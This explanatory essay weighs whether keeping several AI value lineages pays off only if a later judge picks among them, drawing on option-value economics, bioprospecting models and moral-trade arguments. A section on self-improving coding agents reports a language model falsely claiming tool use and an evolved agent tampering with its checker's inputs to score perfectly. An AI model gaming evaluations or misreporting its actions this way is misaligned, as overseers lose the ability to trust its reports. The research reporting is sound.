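# Whether preserving diverse AI value systems requires a later judge to choose among them

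## The hedge and the claim that it needs a judge

In the debate over artificial intelligence, a diversity hedge is the practice of preserving several lines of AI systems with different values because nobody yet knows which values are best. Similarly, a gardener with ten unlabelled seeds can plant all ten, see by June which plants came up well, and give those more of the bed next year. If nobody could ever learn which plants were good, it would be harder to explain why planting all ten was useful. This reasoning leads to the claim that AI diversity is worth having only if some later process can tell which line of systems is good and give it more influence.

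The values in question are those that developers deliberately try to give their AI systems. Each AI lab sets out these values in a document called a "model spec" or "constitution". It then uses the document in post-training, the stage in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. An article in Lawfare, a legal news site, traces this use of "constitution" to a 2022 paper.

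*A Thousand AI Constitutions*, a paper on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that each frontier lab should create many kinds of AI from many constitutions instead of relying on just one. Together, these constitutions would reflect many sets of values. Differences between one company's models and another's would not be enough. The paper argues that diversification lowers risk, adds political legitimacy, creates what it calls emergent value (presumably benefits that no single kind of AI would produce alone), and avoids value lock-in, a state in which the distribution of values or power can no longer change.

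Others have made parts of the same case. Eli Lehrer (2025), in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, argues from risk that if all AIs share the same assumptions, one design flaw could cascade through billions of systems, whereas differing values and architectures would limit its spread. The forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for decentralized AI because the dangers of central control include single points of failure and the permanent embedding of values that much of the world's population opposes. The essay *AI character is a big deal* holds that the best world probably contains AI systems with many different characters, meaning stable dispositions that shape how a system handles ethically significant situations. Lehrer imagines AIs that "debate and restrain each other", but there is otherwise very little in these proposals about who, if anyone,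 would later compare the different AIs.

### Ten lineages

Labs replace their models every few months, so a hedge made of particular models would not last long. It has to be made of lineages, which are lines of AI systems in which each generation inherits most of its values from the one before. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model of selection among AI policies, counts one cycle of training and deployment as a generation. With cycles of three months to a year, between 25 and 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. In the model, unlike in biology, developers decide how faithfully a policy passes from one generation to the next. A lineage might therefore keep its values for a very long time or lose them in a single retraining.

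A lab can pass values to a successor model by training it on the same constitution, or on text that the predecessor wrote. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution in AI, where developers select among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, where later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. Some inheritance may be accidental. In the experiments of *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a "teacher" model prompted to prefer a colour writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers often becomes more likely to name that colour, or a related one, as its favourite. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. It would therefore be rash to rely on accidental inheritance,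 and important values will probably persist only if someone deliberately passes them on.

Suppose ten lineages each control a tenth of all resources, including computing power, money and anything else that brings influence. Each has its own value system, the goals and principles that guide how it uses those resources. One lineage is good, meaning that it uses its resources for what is in fact most worth having. The other nine don't attack anyone, but they use theirs for things that are worth little or nothing by the correct values. Nobody knows which lineage is the good one.

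*What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a very similar case and rejects it. The page accepts that if developers knew how to make one AI in ten good, making a great many AIs might secure "a tenth of the universe", provided the good ones struck a deal on humanity's behalf. But it argues that developers are nowhere near hitting so narrow a target 10 percent of the time, and that a thousand AIs with a thousand slightly different weird goals are no better than one. This is an objection to the hedge itself, since if none of the ten lineages is good, a later judge has no good one to choose. The example here assumes that one of them is good, because the question of a judge arises only on that assumption.

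### The argument in steps

No single text sets out the whole case for needing a judge. The following reconstruction joins pieces that several writers supply.

1. Nobody now knows which value system is best.
2. So it is prudent to keep several lineages with different value systems.
3. The good lineage, whichever it is, then holds only a small share of the resources.
4. How good the future is depends on the size of that share.
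5. So the good lineage's share must grow.
6. It will grow for the right reason only if something makes growth track goodness.
7. So the hedge is worth having only if something makes growth track goodness. That something is the judge.

The opening premise states moral uncertainty, which *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) similarly describes as a lack of universal consensus in philosophy on which decisions are correct in all situations, with moral theories in conflict. But the premise also assumes that a best value system exists, even if we don't know which it is. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that this is generally so. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), he describes ethics as open-textured and full of tragic dilemmas, often with no decisively best answer on which everyone should converge. A reader's comment under the post raises the worry that where one decision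 is correct, correctness should come before variety. The argument for a judge likewise puts correctness first. If Schwitzgebel is right about most of ethics, several of the ten lineages may be about equally good, and a judge would have less to decide.

*The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is the clearest source for the premise that value depends on share. Its toy model has "bodhisattvas", who use most of what they own to pursue the correct values, and "rivals", who want the same resources for something incompatible. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the future achieves B/(R + B) of its possible value. One bodhisattva and nine rivals therefore achieve a tenth of it, as in the ten-lineage example. Forethought states that the formula assumes the correct values are linear in resources, so that twice the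 resources do twice the good. If returns diminish instead, a small share may capture much of what matters, and Forethought thinks the case for diversity then probably gets stronger. The model also has "easygoers", who want little beyond the Milky Way and so leave distant galaxies cheap for others to buy. Where most parties are easygoers, bodhisattvas can end up with a large share of the universe without anyone having judged them better.

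The share "must grow" only if the hedge is meant to do better on average than picking one lineage at random. Under linear values, a certain tenth of the future has the same expected value as a one-in-ten chance of all of it, so keeping ten lineages and never changing their shares only matches a random pick. A larger share would be better, but it does not follow that a tenth is worthless, and a tenth of an enormously good future might be a great deal.

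The closest precedent for the premise about growth and goodness is in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the philosopher William MacAskill, who wants to preserve a plurality of values among human societies. In passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill denies that higher fertility or faster economic growth makes a society morally superior. He thinks moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy, and through persuasion that relies on them. Under a wholly laissez-faire policy, he argues, cultural evolution would determine the future, and the ideologies that produce the most military power and try to eliminate their competitors would suppress the rest. The same reasoning could apply to AI lineages with little change.

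Hanson's reply applies to any proposal to install a judge. He doubts that expert deliberation has changed human values much. He also fears that a central power strong enough to limit competition, or to hold humanity in a long period of moral reflection, could freeze values in place. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition. If he is right, a process strong enough to shift influence towards the good lineage might also be strong enough to end the diversity that made the choice possible.

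### Recognition and amplification

In this argument, a judge is any process, deliberate or not, that distinguishes better lineages from worse ones (recognition) and gives the better ones a larger share of resources or power (amplification).

A proposal in Tech Policy Press, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would assign recognition and amplification to different bodies. A council of 100 people, representative of the United States, would handle recognition by choosing a set of constitutions. Its members would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing on AI. The government would then amplify the chosen constitutions by buying only models that adhere to one of them. Either step could fail on its own. The council might choose well while government contracts remained too small a part of the market to matter, or the contracts might succeed in spreading constitutions that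 the council had chosen badly.

A judge can be a social process rather than a council or other authority. Schwitzgebel reports an argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that societies gain when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most such visions will be mistaken, but a few "might eventually be recognized as genuine moral advances", as happened with the first abolitionists of slavery. Nobody was appointed to decide whether the abolitionists were right. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that MacAskill appeals to John Stuart Mill's defence of free expression, which describes a competition in which the best ideas win. Such a competition would qualify as a judge if it worked as Mill hoped.

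Amplification can also happen without recognition. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), each new AI agent inherited a mutated copy of an existing agent's prompt, so the researchers could trace every agent back to a founder. When the market selected on token use (tokens are the chunks of text a model processes), the leading founder's descendants made up an average of 93% of the final population, and only 1.3 founding lineages survived on average. When it selected on accuracy, the leader's share was 47%, and 5.1 lineages survived. In the neutral condition, the baseline for both markets, one lineage finished with 32%. One lineage came out ahead in each condition, although none of the conditions selected for moral goodness.

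We can check whether a lineage grows because it is good by asking what would have happened if a different lineage had been the good one. Suppose the fourth of the ten lineages is good and its share rises. If the seventh would have risen instead had it been the good one, there is a judge. If the fourth would have risen anyway, because its systems were cheaper to run, then the good lineage was lucky, and nobody had grounds beforehand to put the chance of that above one in ten. A judge can make mistakes and still pass this test, as long as being good improves a lineage's chances of growing.

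### An option or a portfolio

Whether the hedge needs a judge depends on whether it is more like an option or a portfolio. An option is a right to choose later. Someone who pays for the right to buy a house at today's price within a year gains from it only by using it, and will use it sensibly only after learning something about the house or the market. A portfolio is a spread of holdings, and its owner can leave it alone for thirty years and still receive whatever it yields. Option value is the expected gain from being able to choose later with more information instead of committing now, while portfolio value is what the spread is worth if nobody ever changes the proportions.

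Ten lineages can be both a portfolio and an option, and the reasons in *A Thousand AI Constitutions* seem to include both kinds. A flaw found in only one of the ten lineages does less damage even if the shares never change, and a public that finds its own values among the ten may accept the arrangement more readily from the first day. Avoiding lock-in, however, is valuable mainly because somebody or something may later make a change for the better, which lock-in would prevent. Schwitzgebel's own view is at the far end of the portfolio side. He would want a distant planet that no human will ever see or affect to have a diversity of ethical opinion, simply because he thinks such a world is better.

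The claim that the hedge needs a judge has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that the option part of the hedge is worth nothing unless something exercises it well, which is close to true by definition. The strong form is that the whole hedge is worthless without a judge. This is true only if the portfolio part is worth nothing, or less than the resources needed to keep nine other lineages supplied. People who accept all of the early premises can still disagree about how much a spread of values is worth when its shares stay fixed.

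The three main candidates for judge are humans, AI systems and fitness. Humans might choose through elections, public councils like the one above, or a long moral debate of the sort MacAskill recommends. AI systems might choose by assessing one another or by running institutions that allocate resources among lineages. Fitness means how fast a lineage's share of copies, resources or users grows under competition, and it would select among lineages without anyone making a decision.

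## What a later choice adds in expected value

Economists worked out the value of a later choice by studying land development. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry considered whether to develop wild land when nobody knows what it will be worth if left alone. A planner can still develop preserved land next year, but cannot restore developed land. So preserving land has an extra benefit whenever the planner expects to know more next year.

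Suppose a factory on the site would be worth 10 next year, and the untouched land will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with even odds. A planner who must decide today compares 10 with the land's average of 8, and builds. A planner who can wait until the land's value is known builds if it is 0 and preserves the land if it is 16, for an average of 13. The option value is the difference between 13 and 10, which is 3.

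Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give the general formula. Write B(0,θ) for next year's benefit if the land is still wild and B(1,θ) for the benefit if a factory stands on it, where θ is whatever the planner does not yet know. E means the average over all the values that θ might take. Then:

option value = E[max{B(0,θ), B(1,θ)}] − max{E[B(0,θ)], E[B(1,θ)]}

The first term is the average result when the planner learns θ before choosing, and the second is the best average result the planner can get without knowing θ. The difference is never negative, because a planner who knows θ can always make the same choice as one who doesn't.

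A later choice can easily add nothing. If no news about θ arrives, both planners must decide without it. If the untouched land could be worth at most 9, news might arrive but would never change the decision. Learning about a rare plant is also little use to a planner who has already paved over it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that the information has value only because the planner still has the flexibility to act on it.

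Fisher and Hanemann's partly hypothetical example concerns a wild relative of corn that grows back every year without replanting. It was found through a deliberate search in a remote mountain range in Mexico, and crossing it with commercial corn might make corn cheaper. Fisher and Hanemann put the chance of any future benefit at 25% if the land was preserved and 90% if it was developed. The average future benefit was $3.1 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation. The option value was still $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop only if the immediate gain from developing exceeds the immediate gain from preserving by more than that amount.

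Closing down an AI lineage or retraining it to other values corresponds to building on the land. The land model probably understates the value of keeping lineages in one respect. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the planner learns just as much whether or not anyone develops the land, because the research happens elsewhere. Much of the evidence about a lineage's values would come from watching it act, so a lab that ends nine lineages also loses much of what it could have learned. But the model overstates the value of keeping lineages in another respect, because its planner always learns the truth. A judge of values might learn something false and act on it, so a later choice can do harm.

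### A judge who may be wrong

A simple formula allows for this. Take N lineages with equal shares, of which exactly one is good, and let the value of the future be proportional to the good lineage's share, as in Forethought's toy model. A judge picks one lineage and is right with probability a. The judge then takes a fraction m of every lineage's resources and gives all of it to the chosen one. The good lineage keeps (1 − m)/N whatever the judge decides, and gains m if the judge picks it. Its expected share is therefore:

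V = (1 − m)/N + m·a

Here a measures recognition and m measures amplification. How high a can go depends on what evidence of good values exists, and m depends on the judge's power over lineages that may not want to give anything up. With ten lineages, the formula gives these results:

| Case | a | m | Good lineage's share if picked | Its share if not picked | Expected share V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
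| No judge | – | 0 | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fair judge, moderate power | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Fair judge, great power | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Misled judge, great power | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.036 |

The later choice adds m(a − 1/N), which is V minus the no-judge value of 1/N. Because this is a product, a judge with excellent judgement but no power adds nothing, and neither does a powerful judge who chooses at random. The judge helps only if a is greater than 1/N, which is 0.1 here. More power increases the gain when a is above that threshold and the loss when a is below it. Here, doubling m from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the gain from 0.16 to 0.32.

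Choosing at random would give a = 0.1, so a judge who is right only 2% of the time must be systematically misled. This could happen if bad lineages put more effort into looking good than the good one does. The harm also depends on people trusting the judge. If everyone knew that a was 0.02, they could take resources away from whichever lineage the judge recommended, since each of the other nine would have a slightly more than 10% chance of being the good one. In the land model, option value is never negative because the planner knows how much to trust the news.

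The expected share of 0.42 is also a gamble. With a judge, the good lineage has an equal chance of ending up with 82% of everything or 2%, whereas without one its share is 10% for certain. Someone who thinks value is strictly proportional to share should take the gamble. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a future with almost nothing good in it might prefer the guaranteed 10%.

### Against today's best guess

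So far the comparison has been with ten lineages and no judge. A society that wanted to avoid the trouble of keeping ten lineages would back the value system that looks best today rather than pick one at random. If this guess has a 0.3 chance of being right, backing it alone has an expected value of 0.3, three times that of ten equal lineages that nobody ever judges.

With a fair judge of moderate power, the hedge is worth 0.26, which is less than the 0.3 from committing today. If the same judge has great power, it is worth 0.42. If q is the chance that today's guess is right, the hedge breaks even when m(a − 1/N) = q − 1/N. For a judge who is right half the time, that means m = 0.5. Since m can't be more than 1, the hedge does better than committing only if the later judge is more likely to be right than today's guess (a > q). A judge with great power who is right only 30% of the time gives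 0.26, so society would have done better to commit at the start.

Keeping ten lineages also uses resources, for example on nine extra training programmes. If the hedge uses a fraction k of all resources, it delivers (1 − k)V, and it beats the best guess only while k is less than 1 − q/V. At V = 0.42, that limit is about 29% of all resources. At V = 0.26, the hedge would do worse than the best guess even if it used no resources. A perfect judge with complete power would justify using up to 70%, although it is hard to imagine anyone getting such a judge.

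These limits depend on giving every lineage an equal share, a hedge that leaves today's favourite with only a tenth of the resources. Suppose instead that the favourite holds nearly everything and the other nine hold just enough to survive. If the judge can still move a fraction m of all resources, the expected share is roughly (1 − m)q + m·a, or q + m(a − q). The fair judge now gives 0.38 with moderate power, which is better than 0.3, and 0.46 with great power. On this arithmetic, the lineages need to survive until the judge chooses, but they don't need equal shares. However, a favourite holding nearly everything would have to give up a great deal of it if the judge chose another lineage, and the judge would probably learn less from nine tiny lineages about how their values work out at scale. Both m and a might therefore be lower than under equal shares, though it is hard to say by how much.

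With a = 0.5, m = 0.8 and equal shares, the judge adds 0.32 to the value of lineages that somebody has already decided to keep. Keeping them gains only 0.12 over committing to the best guess, before costs. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a diversity hedge needs the second figure, minus those costs. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, draws a similar distinction between two measures that Fisher had argued were formally equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's measure captures the value of learning for someone who has already preserved the land, while the measure that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment captures the net value of preserving it.

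### How many lineages are worth keeping

In the 1990s some conservationists hoped that drug companies would pay to protect rainforests, because any wild species might yield a new medicine. In *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996) calculated how much a company should pay for one more species to test. In their model, a company tests species one at a time with an assay, a laboratory test for the effect it wants, and stops at the first success. The assay serves as the later judge, and they assume it makes no errors.

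Let p be the chance that any one species works, R the payoff from a success and c the cost of a test. If the company already has n species, one more is worth:

(pR − c)(1 − p)^n

The expected profit from testing the new species is pR − c, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that the company will need to test it because all the others have failed. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the figures that Simpson and colleagues used: a success chance (p) of 0.000012, a payoff (R) of $450 million, a cost (c) of $3,600 per test and 250,000 species (n). With these figures, an extra species is worth about $90 to a single search. If p were ten times higher, it would be worth practically nothing, since an earlier species would almost certainly have worked. If p were below 0.000008, the average test would lose money. Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity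 Prospecting* (1997) illustrates the redundancy with caffeine, which a searcher could find in tea or coffee.

This value came to at most about $21 per hectare of land, even in the habitats richest in species. Wild species as a whole can still be valuable to medicine. Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, compare the result to the old paradox that water is essential but cheap, while diamonds are neither. They also conclude that faster testing probably would not make an extra species much more valuable, because if the extra species were worth a lot, companies would already have paid to reach it sooner.

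The same reasoning applies to lineages with a small change to the example. Suppose that each lineage has an independent one-in-ten chance of being good, and that a perfect judge can give everything to a good one if there is one. If the best possible future is worth 1, adding a lineage to n others raises the expected value by 0.1 × 0.9^n, ignoring the resources needed to keep it. The first lineage adds 0.1, the eleventh about 0.035 and the thirty-first about 0.004. If keeping each lineage took resources worth 0.01, the twenty-second would be the last worth keeping.

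Without a judge, every lineage after the first still adds no value on average. This is probably the clearest form of the argument that preserving diversity requires a judge, though it depends on value being proportional to share.

Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that drug researchers use clues to choose which species to test, rather than testing them at random. Plants can't run away from insects, so many of them make chemical defences. One company found an anticoagulant after screening the venom of only seventy species of snakes. A promising species is valuable because it saves the cost of testing many unpromising ones. In the published version, Rausser and Small valued the best land, in western Ecuador, at $9,177 per hectare.

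Most of the gap between $21 and $9,177 arose because the two teams used different figures for such things as the number of species and the cost of a test. Clues accounted for little of it. When Costello and Ward reran Rausser and Small's model with the species in random order, the value of the land in Ecuador fell by only about 4%, to $8,836. Even searching the worst leads first gave $8,455. Using figures from published research and laboratories, Costello and Ward estimated an average of $1.23 per hectare for the best land. This rose to $14 when they let some groups of species be much more promising than others and had the company test the promising groups first. Prior information therefore raised the value, but not nearly enough to save a forest.

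For AI, the equivalent of a clue would be a reason to think, before any test, that certain value systems are more likely to be good. A hedge could then keep fewer lineages by leaving out the least promising ones. Rausser and Small also found that cheaper testing reduces the premium on promising leads, because those leads then save less money on searching. If judging lineages ever became easy and reliable, there would be less reason to be selective at the start.

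The results of these models depend heavily on the number of candidates. Costello and Ward estimate that if only 62,500 plant species were left, the best land would be worth an average of $700 per hectare. Ten lineages is far fewer, so the discouraging result for the 250,001st plant does not apply to the tenth lineage.

### Coding agents with an archive

Some recent experiments on self-improving AI systems have measured the benefit of keeping many variants and choosing among them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that produces a family tree of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. The language model stays the same throughout, and each generation inherits its parent's program, so these are lineages of code, not of values. The system tests its changes, whereas the Gödel machine it is named after, a theoretical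 AI, rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

The system starts with one agent. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that have high scores and few offspring but never ruling any out completely. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent then takes a benchmark of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agents had these scores on two benchmarks:

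| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, always modifies the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, any agent can be a parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The difference between 50.0% and 23.0% reflects both variety and choice, because the version without an archive has neither. It builds on its latest working agent even when an earlier one was better. Choosing by score accounts for the rise from 23.0% to 39.7%, and also building on agents that were not the best accounts for the rise from there to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues did not test a system that kept an archive but ignored its scores, which would have been the closest thing to a hedge without a judge.

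The last step in the table also shows why, with several rounds of judging, there is a reason to leave something for the lineages that are currently behind. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their own parents, and a judge who gave everything to the leader in each round would have lost that line. The formula for V leaves this out because it has only one round, so if a is above 1/N, V is always highest at the largest possible m. Keeping the trailing lineages in the archive takes almost no resources, because an agent uses no computing power until the system picks it.

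A successor, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, reports that an agent's own score does not reliably predict how good its descendants will be, so it judges agents by their descendants. For each agent, the system counts the tasks solved and failed by the agent and all its descendants. It turns the two totals into a probability distribution for the family's success rate, draws a number at random from each family's distribution and extends the agent with the highest draw. Families with few results have wide distributions, so their agents are sometimes chosen again. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score as 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, but that system used a different language model, so the comparison with 50.0% means little. A judge of AI values could likewise assess what a lineage becomes over several generations, but it would have to keep some unimpressive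 lineages going for quite a long time.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets lineages of agents learn from one another. When two agents from different lineages have tried the same task, the system can show an agent that failed what the other one did and prompt it to improve its own code. With the same language model, starting agent and number of tests, this system scored 78.3% on SWE-bench tasks, against 73.3% for the Huxley system. On Polyglot it scored 93.2%, against 77.9%. Without the comparisons between lineages, its Polyglot score was only 74.6%. So one lineage can improve another without taking resources from it. This still involves some recognition, because the benchmark shows which agent solved the task.

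Liu and colleagues also tested the agents that had evolved on Polyglot against a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Huxley system's agent scored 13.3%, slightly below its starting agent's 16.7%, while the Mendel system's agent scored 26.7%. The drop may be noise, but the Huxley agent's 27-point gain on Polyglot clearly did not carry over, which shows that a lineage can improve greatly on the judge's measure without becoming much better at other tasks.

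Zhang and colleagues saw a worse failure when they gave the Darwin system a different goal. The language model sometimes reported using a software tool when it hadn't, and the new goal was to evolve agents that didn't do this. An automatic check scored each agent out of 2. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67. Another scored 2 by interfering with the information the check relied on, without solving the problem, so a judge who chose by score would have picked it over the agent that made real progress.

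This happened even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found such gaming more common when the agents could see the code. Later systems have treated the judge in different ways. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes one that keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which an AI reviewer evolves along with the coding agents it reviews. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin system so that agents can also rewrite the procedure by which they improve themselves. An evolving reviewer might keep up with new tricks that would fool a fixed test. But if the reviewer's success depends on the scores it gives, it could drift towards approving whatever the agents produce, and a would fall without anyone noticing.

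## How diversity can pay when nobody chooses

The claim that a diversity hedge needs a judge assumes that the good lineage can do only a little good with the share it already has. The calculations so far included this assumption by treating value as proportional to share. That is why ten fixed, equal shares reduced variance but did no better on average than one lineage picked at random.

Other relationships between share and value give very different results. In the table below, s is the good lineage's share, and the judge is the same fair judge with great power as before, who is right half the time and moves 80% of all resources.

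| Value of the future | One lineage picked at random | Ten equal shares, no judge | Ten equal shares, fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (proportional) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| √s (diminishing returns) | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Full value once s reaches 5%, proportionally less below that | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| s² (increasing returns) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

With diminishing returns, the hedge is worth three times as much as a random pick even without a judge, and slightly more than backing today's best guess, which had a 0.3 chance of being right. Adding a judge raises the hedge's value by only about two-thirds, whereas the same judge quadruples it under proportional value.

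In the third row, the judge does harm. The good lineage already has all it needs, and a judge who picks the wrong lineage cuts its share to 2%, so even a judge five times as accurate as chance can make things worse. In the last row, the good lineage's best projects work only at a vast scale, so ten fixed shares are much worse than a random pick, and a judge helps a great deal. Nobody knows which row is right, partly because value systems differ on how much more good comes from more resources.

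### Splitting resources under moral uncertainty

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare several rules for a similar decision, made by an individual who doesn't know which moral theory is right. Under "My Favourite Theory", the person follows whichever theory seems most likely. Under "Maximise Expected Choice-worthiness", they score each option by every theory, weight the scores by each theory's probability, and take the option with the highest total. Newberry and Ord propose a moral parliament, an imaginary assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote.

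In their example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The pie would please her most, and she gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare counts. Her other theories all forbid the pie, and one of them, to which she gives 10% credence, also counts strongly against eating clams. My Favourite Theory selects the pie. Newberry and Ord think that the other two rules would probably both select the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

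These rules favour splitting resources among lineages less often than the dinner example suggests. If every theory counts value in proportion to resources, maximizing expected choice-worthiness means giving everything to one lineage. That can even be the lineage favoured by a very unlikely theory, if the stakes under that theory are enormous, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. With diminishing returns, the same rule does favour a split. Suppose the favourite has a 0.3 chance of being good and the other nine lineages divide the remaining 0.7 equally. If value is √s, where s is the good lineage's share of the resources, the best division gives the favourite about 62% and each of the others about 4%. Its expected value is 0.38, compared with 0.32 for equal shares and 0.30 for giving everything to the favourite.

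The moral parliament does more to encourage compromise. In Newberry and Ord's preferred version, the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with small minorities. A theory's power depends only on its probability, so raising the stakes it assigns to a decision doesn't increase its influence. But a delegate whose theory is linear in resources values a 10% chance of everything as much as a guaranteed tenth, and so has no reason to bargain for a split. If all the delegates were like this, the most probable theory might win the vote and take everything. The parliament can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which Newberry and Ord consider a major theoretical defect.

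So moral uncertainty alone doesn't justify splitting resources. Either returns must diminish, or the parties must have something to offer each other.

### Buying what nobody else wants

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* illustrates the second possibility with a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth but could buy most of these coins, because most owners would rather have his money. Moral trade works similarly. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world is better as a result.

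In Forethought's model of moral diversity, the trade is an auction of the resources of space. Easygoers bid for nearby galaxies, so the bodhisattvas and rivals split the distant ones in proportion to their numbers. The model draws each powerholder at random from a population in which a fraction p are bodhisattvas and a fraction q are rivals.

With N powerholders, the chance that none of them is a bodhisattva or a rival is (1 − p − q)^N. In that case nobody uses the distant galaxies for the correct values, and the model counts the future as worth nothing. Otherwise there is at least one bidder, and each bidder is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), which is also the share that bodhisattvas win on average. Multiplying this share by the chance of having a bidder gives:

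expected value = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The expected value is then 0.0001 with a single powerholder, about 0.09 with 1,000, and 0.43 with 10,000. With many more, it levels off at 0.5. Adding powerholders beyond that point brings the actual result closer to the expected value but no longer raises the expected value.

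If there are no rivals, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same value that a perfect judge with complete power achieved earlier, when each lineage had an independent chance of being good. The auction matches that result without anyone knowing who the bodhisattvas are, because only they want distant galaxies enough to pay for them. With rivals, the auction can't do as well as a perfect judge, because it treats a bodhisattva and an equally rich rival alike.

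The good lineage's share of the distant resources therefore depends on what the other nine lineages want. It gets a tenth if all nine are rivals, a quarter if three are rivals and six are easygoers, and nearly all if all nine are easygoers.

Forethought estimates the share of people who are bodhisattvas by multiplying three rough guesses. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to doing good with most of their resources, 10–50% of those might reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of those who do might start from the right intuitions. The result ranges from one in four to one in a million. Rivals are probably about as common, since they also need ambitions large enough to fill distant galaxies. If rivals are much more common, the maximum expected value is low. With one bodhisattva in 10,000 people and one rival in ten, it is about 0.001.

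Even a ceiling of 0.5 would be a good result by some standards. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one.

However, some easygoers may become rivals as they get richer. Forethought points out that very rich people may already have satisfied the wants that are easy to satisfy, and start spending on wants that grow in proportion to their resources. A bargain struck before everyone becomes rich might therefore be much better for the bodhisattvas than one struck afterwards.

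### When everyone wants everything

Trade is harder between parties whose values are linear and who care about the same resources. They might still gain by creating a hybrid good, which satisfies two value systems at once. For example, someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Each could then get nearly full value from all their combined resources.

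With two equally rich parties, such a trade at most doubles what each would get alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains that to gain a hundredfold, traders would need a hybrid that was nearly ideal for a hundred value systems, and such a hybrid probably doesn't exist. Similar values don't necessarily help either. Forethought imagines two people who both think worship is what matters but disagree about which god to worship. Either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other.

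Larger gains are possible if everyone also cares a little about the same thing, which Forethought calls a moral public good. Suppose each of N equally rich parties gets 1 unit of value from spending a dollar on its own favourite project, and m units from each dollar that anyone spends on a shared project. Left alone, each party spends everything on its favourite, because m is less than 1. If they all agree to move one dollar, each loses 1 and gains mN. The deal is worthwhile when mN is at least 1, or equivalently:

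N ≥ 1/m

For example, a million people might each own a galaxy and care a thousand times more about their own project than about a shared one. If they all fund the shared project, each gets a thousand times as much value as if they had all funded their own. As with the auction, nobody has to decide whose values are best.

Ten lineages could make such a deal only if each valued the shared project at least a tenth as much as its own. Forethought's best guess is that this fraction, m, is equally likely to fall in each factor-of-ten range between one in a million and 1. On that guess, ten powerholders would have about a one-in-six chance of meeting the condition. A million would almost always meet it, because each would need to value the shared project only a millionth as much as its own.

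The agreement also needs enforcement, because each party does best if the others contribute and it doesn't. Forethought initially hoped that advanced AI would let people solve this with voluntary contracts, but now doubts it. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses. If it takes effect when 90% sign, each person has a reason to let others contribute instead. People might even change their own values to stop caring about the shared project, so that they aren't asked to contribute. Forethought therefore thinks that a government with the power to tax is currently the best option.

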